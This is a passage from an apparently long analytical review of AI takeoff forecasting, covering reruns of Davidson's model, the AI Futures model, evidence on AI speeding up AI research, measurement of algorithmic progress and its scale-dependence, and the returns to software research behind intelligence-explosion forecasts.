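Another reviewer, whom Davidson encouraged to publish, gave five arguments for later dates. One was that progress slows more than Davidson assumes when many researchers work at the same time instead of one after another. At Davidson's setting of 0.7, doubling the research effort makes progress 2^0.7, or 1.6, times as fast. At the reviewer's setting of 0.1, it makes progress only 1.07 times as fast, which pushes the best-guess date back by about five years. The reviewer's setting is extreme, but Davidson's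 analysis ranks this input third in importance for takeoff speed, after the AGI requirement and the gap. A July 2026 report in *The future of AI*, Epoch AI's collection of forecasting research, argues that the slowdown from parallel work could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated research.

### The 2025 re-run

The re-run that Alexander cites changed two inputs. The first was the growth of effective compute, which had been about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in the original model. The second was the compute required for full automation. The forecaster estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and extrapolated from there to a requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure.

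| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Current automation | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

His overall mean was 2030, which allows for slower scenarios. The new growth rates come from measured trends, but the 2.5% figure is much less certain because benchmark scores do not measure what share of a researcher's work AI can take over. He considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. In his aggressive scenario, which started from 10%, AI automated every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

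### What later models kept

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) groups Epoch AI's GATE with Davidson's model because both take the compute requirement from Bio Anchors and simulate the effect of automation on research. GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

The AI Futures Project kept effective compute and the feedback from AI to software research, but replaced the brain comparison with METR's time horizon. Its model also tracks "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. After AI automates coding, a shortage of chips for experiments limits the gains from writing code faster, so better taste becomes the main source of acceleration. The model leaves out Davidson's other two routes, automated hardware research and a faster-growing economy. It gave a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years. Eli Lifland,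 one of the model's developers, raised this to 60%, largely because of these omissions.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder later moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In the following update, Lifland and colleagues added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a starting uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

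All the methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But they chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They also accounted for the time it takes to retrain a model with better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Their website now defaults to an index of benchmark performance instead of effective compute, partly because treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seemed "increasingly fraught".

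### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Employees probably overestimate the benefit, and the growth is also uncertain because the first figure is a median among heavy users while the second is an average. Even a true 4x uplift in coding would not make research four times as fast, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for results.

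Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the other 12% counted as fully automated tasks, Davidson's formula would give a gain of 1.14x to 1.5x, and only in coding. The lab's internal capabilities index had risen steadily, and the lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

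Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, gave a different account in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because it is based on a measured trend. The trend METR assessed at Anthropic did steepen, but how much AI contributed to that is unknown.

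## Whether better software can be counted as extra compute

Cotra and Davidson both treat better software as a multiplier on physical compute. This works if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, and if researchers can measure how fast the multiplier grows. Recent evidence casts doubt on both conditions.

### How fast software improves

Researchers measure software progress in two ways. They track how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time, as Hernandez and Brown did for image classifiers, or they fit an equation relating capability to compute and release date across many models. The second method uses more data but gives a wrong estimate if the equation is wrong.

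Epoch AI's 2026 review collected results from both methods, including two by Ho and colleagues, one by Scher, and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. These results mostly cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Both | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Equation | 3x | 2x to 40x (95%) |
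| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Both | 6x | 2x to 50x across model families |
| Scher (2025) | Fixed capability | 16x | 2x to 200x (80%), around Scher's overall guess of 20x |
| Epoch AI reviewer's best guess, including post-training | Judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

In the earlier example, physical compute grows 4x a year and AGI requires four more OOMs. AGI would then take 4.4 years if software progress is 2x a year, and 1.7 years if it is 50x a year.

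The intervals are wide mainly because the data are poor. Companies often keep training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. A fixed-capability estimate may therefore depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. The gap probably reflects differences between the two companies more than it reflects a month of progress.

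Such differences can also distort the equations' results. Ho and colleagues assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given date. If labs with more compute also have better algorithms, the equation can attribute the effects of one to the other. Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. Developers also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates progress, while the lack of data on later stages of training probably hides some of it.

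Epoch AI still concludes that software efficiency grows several-fold each year, because different methods give estimates of roughly that size. This is enough to reject Cotra's original assumption, but not to choose between 3x and 10x a year.

### Gains that grow with scale

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. They tested activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers on a small Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models.

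Most of these changes gave a gain of less than 2x. Their gains also overlapped, so all the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM architecture to the Transformer, gave an improvement of only 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Estimates from other studies for better data, tokenizers and "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each token, bring the total to about 76x. That leaves a gap of roughly 290x.

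The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. An earlier version of the paper, which Epoch AI discusses, reported a Transformer advantage of 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In both versions, the advantage grows with scale.

The fitted curves show what this does to effective compute. Above an irreducible minimum, the Transformer's error falls in proportion to C^−0.093, where C is training compute, and the LSTM's falls in proportion to C^−0.067. The LSTM compute needed to match a Transformer is therefore proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The formula becomes

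effective compute = s(C) × C, where s(C) is proportional to C^0.39

Ten times more physical compute now raises software efficiency by about 2.4x and effective compute by about 24x, even if nobody develops new techniques. The growth rates of software and physical compute still sum to the growth rate of effective compute, but a forecaster can no longer change one and hold the other fixed. If companies stop building larger clusters, some of the apparent software progress also stops.

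Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and estimate a total gain from better software of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. At a fixed 10^16 FLOP, the gain is only about 20x, or 1.3x a year. A small developer that never increased its budget would have seen slower progress in software than in hardware.

Two changes account for 88% of the larger gain on a log scale. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 72%, and most of the rest comes from a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. The "Kaplan" recipe of 2020 put too much of any additional compute into larger models, while the "Chinchilla" recipe of 2022 increased model size and data equally. The benefit of this correction grew with scale. Gains concentrated in a few large changes look more like the new paradigms Yudkowsky expected than a steady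 stream of improvements.

The measured speed of software progress also depends on the choice of baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers train the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute each year. Its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer, so by that measure there is no growth. A forecaster who extrapolates the LSTM-based trend could expect future compute savings that current developers won't get.

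The size of these effects is uncertain. The largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude. A 25% change in the gap between the two exponents can move the total from 3,360x to as low as 485x or as high as 35,860x, even when the curve still matches the measured error at 10^16 FLOP. The earlier version of the paper gave a total of more than 20,000x at 10^23 FLOP. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling Transformers, and better LSTM settings might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

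Other studies disagree about whether architecture affects how quickly error falls with scale. Some found that it makes little difference, but a study of speech models also found that error falls faster for Transformers. The experiments are good evidence that treating better software as a constant multiplier on compute is sometimes wrong, but weak evidence about how wrong it is for frontier models. They also did not test different datasets or the reinforcement learning that has become important since 2023.

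### Data, distillation and post-training

Better data may explain much of the progress that those experiments missed. According to Epoch AI, Beren Millidge makes the best case for this. He points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Companies also pay billions of dollars for data. If Millidge is right, "algorithmic progress" is a poor name for the trend, and forecasters need to know whether developers can keep improving the data.

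Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea by combining model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. With training runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12x gain in efficiency and better model designs gave 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year, which is slower than any of the main estimates above.

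Small models may benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, so the experiment could overstate the role of data at the frontier. It could also understate the value of model research. Patel and Han suggest that much of that research made very large training runs possible by preventing instability and memory problems, a benefit that would not show up in a measure of compute saved at 10^19 FLOP.

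Distillation can make software progress look faster than it is, because researchers usually count only the smaller model's training compute and leave out that of the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of BERT's capability with about 3% of its training compute, but this apparent gain of more than thirty times depends on the compute already used to train BERT. Synthetic data from a larger model raises the same problem. Uncounted compute can't fully explain fast software progress, since some studies tried to exclude models trained in these ways and still found it.

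Post-training makes it harder still to count better software as extra compute. It covers everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason through problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model, o3. Their pretraining results were about equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference in pretraining even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training.

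Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast open-weight reasoning models improve when the quality of their pretraining stays the same. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, still rise about half as fast as the best scores among open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times faster than other models.

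A forecaster can convert these gains into effective compute. One estimate in Epoch AI's review equates the gain from early reasoning models on science and maths benchmarks with a tenfold saving in training compute. But part of that gain comes from the trade Davidson describes, in which extra runtime compute substitutes for training compute. The conversion also depends on the task, so a single total for effective compute can't show whether a model is better at everything or only at problems that benefit from longer reasoning.

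### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a long series of pretraining results. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI systems mostly draw on the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a large body of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict text before any post-training.

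The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct next token, so lower values are better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code.

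The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability a model assigned to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before February and 17% a year afterward.

This is evidence that effective compute in pretraining grew faster. Under an ordinary scaling law, steady growth in effective compute brings smaller and smaller falls in loss, so a steeper fall requires faster growth. But a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not imply a sevenfold change in software progress, because converting loss into compute requires the scaling curve for this test, including the lowest loss any model could reach.

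Suppose the loss falls by 0.156 from 0.9, and the part of the loss above its minimum possible value shrinks with compute as it did for Gundlach's Transformers. The fall represents about 8 times more effective compute if the minimum is zero, and about 56 times more if it is 0.4. Nobody knows the real minimum. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this "unknown floor" among the problems that Pachocki acknowledges.

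Even a correct conversion would give only the product of software efficiency and physical compute. OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the two. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a possible explanation for the chart's steep slope that requires no sudden improvement in research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models on chips it already had. If so, the steep slope partly makes up for the flat period before it, and forecasters should not extrapolate that slope far into the future.

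Mowshowitz reports concerns that the test set is small and that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, but he doubts that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. The test also uses code, so a model trained on more code might improve on it more than on other tasks.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record therefore doesn't show that overall software progress stalled during the flat stretch or that overall capability accelerated sevenfold during the steep one. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader capability indexes show no matching break in trend. METR's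 tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

### Software progress without more chips

The nature of software progress matters most after AI has automated AI research. Davidson's forecast that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year relies on software improving much faster than companies can build chips. Whether that improvement could keep accelerating depends on the returns to software research, usually written r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes software four times as efficient.

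Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling software efficiency doubles the research done each month. To double efficiency again, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

| Returns to software research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
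| 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.71 |

If the number of doublings is above 1, progress speeds up until it meets some other limit. If it is below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last and the feedback loop fades. Davidson's 2023 figure of 1.25 is slightly above 1, and Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides.

Researchers commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Some published estimates assume that software improves 3x a year. On a log scale, 10x a year is 2.1 times as fast as 3x, so using 10x instead would roughly double those estimates and make runaway progress look more likely.

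Epoch AI argues that scale-dependence instead makes an explosion less likely. If much of the measured gain came from using existing inventions in larger training runs, the usual calculation attributes to research some progress that came from additional chips. With a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would disappear. Researchers may also need large runs to discover which ideas work at scale. The reviewer now considers an explosion less likely, but doesn't rule it out, since automated researchers might find inventions that help a great deal at existing scales.

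In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a post in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, Davidson (2026) agrees about the direction of the effect but expects it to be small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so training compute has little time to grow and inflate each result.

In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the new algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5x.

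On a log scale, that correction lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. It would reduce an r of 1.25 to about 0.95, below the threshold of 1, although a much higher estimate would stay above it. If r is close to 1, even a modest bias could therefore change which side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

Gundlach's experiments give Davidson some support. The Transformer improvements since 2017 tested in them barely changed how error falls with scale, so comparisons between recent models may contain little of this bias. But those improvements also saved little compute. If companies gain 10x a year over their own recent algorithms, most of that gain probably comes from sources the experiments did not cover, such as data and post-training. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many data improvements by trying them out. That would help software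 progress continue on fixed hardware, unless the benefits of better data also depend on scale.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's assessment of Anthropic as evidence that additional AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a compute shortage. He thinks this counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later, and the assessment doesn't show how much of the progress depended on larger training runs. AI companies could measure this directly by training models with their new algorithms at the previous year's scale, and they could publish the results.
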